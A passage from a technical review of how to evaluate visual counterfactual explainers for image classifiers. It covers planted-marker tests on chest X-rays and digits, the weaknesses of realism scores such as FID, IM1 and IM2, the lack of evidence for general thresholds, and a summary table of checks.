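4. Generate counterfactuals in both directions, for images with and without the marker.
5. Repeat with a classifier that ignores the marker.

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) ran much of this test in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They put a black dot with a 9-pixel radius in the centre of some chest X-rays. By their counts, 5,413 of 6,939 X-rays with pneumonia had the dot, compared with 883 of 8,851 healthy ones. They trained one classifier normally and another to do well on every combination of disease and dot, which discourages it from using the dot. They repeated the experiment with real medical devices that often appeared alongside fluid around the lungs.

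A GAN-based method produced the counterfactuals. To score them, Kumar and colleagues trained a detector d for the dot or device and measured |d(x) − d(x_c)|, the change in its output between the original x and the counterfactual x_c.

| | Dot: ordinary classifier | Dot: second classifier | Devices: ordinary classifier | Devices: second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in detector output | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
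| Change in prediction | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SSIM with the original | 0.980 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.984 |

The counterfactuals revealed the shortcut, which was not visible in the usual scores. For healthy patients with a dot, the ordinary classifier's counterfactuals made the dot bigger.

The detector score is a weak test of decoders because it compares the counterfactual with the original, so a decoder that erased every dot would also score high. That probably didn't happen in this experiment, since the dots mostly stayed when the classifier didn't use them. In general, it is safer to measure the change from x̂ and to check that the decoder can add a dot as well as remove one. Kumar and colleagues' generators had trained on images with dots and could copy detail through skip connections. An off-the-shelf decoder that works from a short code might well fail.

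A low detector score can also be deliberate. *DeCoDEx* (2024) uses a detector to stop a diffusion model from changing the dot, so that its counterfactuals show the disease. A user looking for shortcuts would have to switch this guidance off.

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, used a cleaner test, FakeMNIST. It gives handwritten digits random labels and encodes each label in ten pixels in the top left corner. Only those pixels predict the label, so any change to the digit is a mistake. An invertible generative model changed only the label pixels, while a plain search over pixels and a search guided by an autoencoder also altered the digits. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the generative model was explaining its own classifier and the other two methods were explaining a different one.

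*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) builds a classifier with a known bias, without retraining, by adding one face classifier's output to another's. It then checks whether the counterfactuals reveal that bias. A user could combine a smile classifier with a make-up classifier, for example. The smile classifier alone should serve as a control, because the decoder may add make-up even without the added bias.

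A user can also compare the changes inside and outside the marker's known location, without training a detector. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) does this with a score that multiplies the absolute change at each pixel by +1 or −1, according to a mask of the causal features, and adds up the results. Reconstruction error can outweigh the counterfactual's own changes in such a sum. Kumar and colleagues' dot covers about 254 of 262,144 pixels. If a counterfactual changes each dot pixel by 1 and the decoder shifts every other pixel by 0.01, the total change outside the dot is about ten times the change inside it. Measuring changes from the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original image removes this error too.

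Bender, Kunz and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help repair a classifier with a planted shortcut. On synthetic images of squares, the brightness of the background predicted the brightness of the square in 98% of training images. Retraining with counterfactuals from SCE removed 91% of the classifier's errors on balanced test images, while those from a plain diffusion autoencoder removed none. For ACE, another diffusion-based method, the average was 39% with a standard deviation of 39 points over four runs, so a single run can be misleading. Because this test covers the whole method, a user who sees it fail still has to check whether the decoder can reconstruct the planted feature to find out whether the decoder or the search caused the failure.

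Jeanneret and colleagues' objection to extreme artificial correlations applies to all these tests, because a large black dot is easier for a decoder to draw than faint scanner noise. It would be more useful to shrink and fade the marker until the decoder can no longer reproduce it, which would reveal the smallest feature an explanation could show. Even then, the result would hold only for features similar to the marker.

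### Why realism scores mislead

Realism scores are popular because they need no labels for the features a model uses. But Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a poor-quality image that correctly reveals those features is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't.

FID is calculated without matching each counterfactual to its original. In the more complex of two tests on faces by Melistas and colleagues, the GAN had a better FID than the hierarchical VAE (27.9 against 35.7), although it failed to preserve people's identity and background.

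The IM1 and IM2 scores do look at individual counterfactuals, using extra autoencoders. For a counterfactual c that moves an image from class p to class q,

IM1 = ‖c − AE_q(c)‖² / (‖c − AE_p(c)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_q(c) − AE(c)‖² / (‖c‖₁ + ε)

AE_p and AE_q are autoencoders trained only on classes p and q, AE is trained on all classes, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower scores are supposed to be better. An IM1 below 1 means the target class's autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual more accurately than the original class's does.

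IM1 and IM2 check one decoder with several others, which can have the same faults. If neither class's autoencoder can reconstruct a hospital marker, adding the marker barely affects IM1. Some classes are also easier to reconstruct than others, which lowers their scores regardless of the explanation's quality. Hvilshøj and colleagues show an almost black image that gets a better IM2 score than a readable 8. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) drops IM2 because the score did not differ significantly between real data and junk.

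Hvilshøj and colleagues used celebrity faces to compare the three methods from the FakeMNIST test. The last column gives the share of counterfactuals on which a second classifier agreed with the classifier being explained.

| Method | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search over pixels | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 83% |
| Search guided by an autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 33% |
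| Invertible generative model | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 90% |

IM1 and IM2 give the methods nearly the same scores, with slightly better ones for the plain search, whose changes resemble adversarial examples. FID, calculated here with a classifier's features instead of Inception's, ranks the generative model first, as a human observer would. On handwritten digits, however, the same FID gave the plain search the better score (24.9 against 37.9), even though the target digits it produced were hard to recognise.

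The second classifier's prediction is more informative about adversarial changes, but this check penalises a counterfactual that adds a hospital marker only the explained model relies on, even though the counterfactual correctly shows what that model uses.

Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, tested how far plausibility scores agree, using five counterfactual methods, nine classifiers and every target class. Besides IM1, the scores included the average structural similarity between a counterfactual and real images of the target class, and Moran's I, which is high when neighbouring pixels have similar values. Across 22,877 counterfactuals of handwritten digits, structural similarity had a rank correlation of 0.01 with IM1 and 0.26 with Moran's I. On 12,353 small colour photographs, the correlations were −0.07 and 0.17.

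Which method ranks best can depend on the score used. A method guided by class prototypes had the best IM1 and the worst Moran's I on both datasets. A drawback of using Moran's I to test decoders is that blurring an image tends to raise the score, because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike.

### Which thresholds have evidence behind them

The best-justified threshold for judging a reconstruction is the explained model's own decision threshold. If the model's outputs for the original and the reconstruction fall on opposite sides of it, the decision has changed, however high the similarity scores are. How many such changes are acceptable depends on the application.

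Wang and colleagues' threshold for double reconstruction has a statistical basis only for tracing generated images. Yang and colleagues' mask sizes are design choices. Kumar and colleagues' detector scores of 0.80 and 0.12 are far enough apart to distinguish their two classifiers but do not establish a cut-off for other markers or decoders.

None of these studies supports a general threshold for SSIM, LPIPS, FID, IM1 or the similarity of attribution maps. Reference points are more useful. For example, Monteiro and colleagues report composition errors of 0 for a copied image and 19.0 for a random code. A user who wants a threshold for their own setting can plot a score against the prediction gap on held-out target images. If the two are unrelated, no threshold on that score will guard against explanations distorted by the decoder.

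| Check | Procedure | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out reconstruction | Measure the error by class and region on target data | Blurred or missing features in marked regions | Features nobody marked; poor edits |
| Frozen model | Compare predictions and attribution maps for x and x̂ | Prediction gaps, changed decisions, changed maps | Features absent from the test images; poor edits |
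| Reference autoencoder | Train the same design only to reconstruct, then compare | Decoder losses mistaken for the classifier's | Correlated detail that both decoders add |
| Random classifier | Explain a network with random weights | Changes that occur whatever the classifier computes | Detail added alongside a feature the classifier uses |
| Composition | Request the existing attributes, once and repeatedly | Loss of the original image's identity | A model that never makes the edit |
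| Reversibility | Change an attribute and change it back | Information lost during an edit | A model that never makes the edit; edits with no unique way back |
| Effectiveness | Estimate the attributes of the edited image | Failed edits; unwanted changes to labelled attributes | Unlabelled attributes; a biased pseudo-oracle |
| Invertibility mask | Predict which regions the generator cannot rebuild | Unfamiliar objects in one image | Errors of shape that alignment corrects; features absent from the image |
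| Double reconstruction | Divide the first pass's error by the second's | An image unlike those the decoder produces | Errors that repeat on each pass; harm to the prediction |
| Planted feature | Train a classifier on a known marker and look for it in reconstructions and counterfactuals | A decoder or search that cannot show the marker | Natural features unlike the marker |
| FID | Compare a set of counterfactuals with real images | Widespread unrealistic detail | Changes of identity; rare features; unfaithful explanations |
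| IM1 and IM2 | Compare reconstructions by class-specific autoencoders | Some large departures from the target class in simple images | Small changes; faults that the autoencoders share |
| Second classifier | Count how often it agrees with the explained model | Many adversarial changes | Adversarial changes that fool both; it also rejects valid evidence of a shortcut only one model uses |
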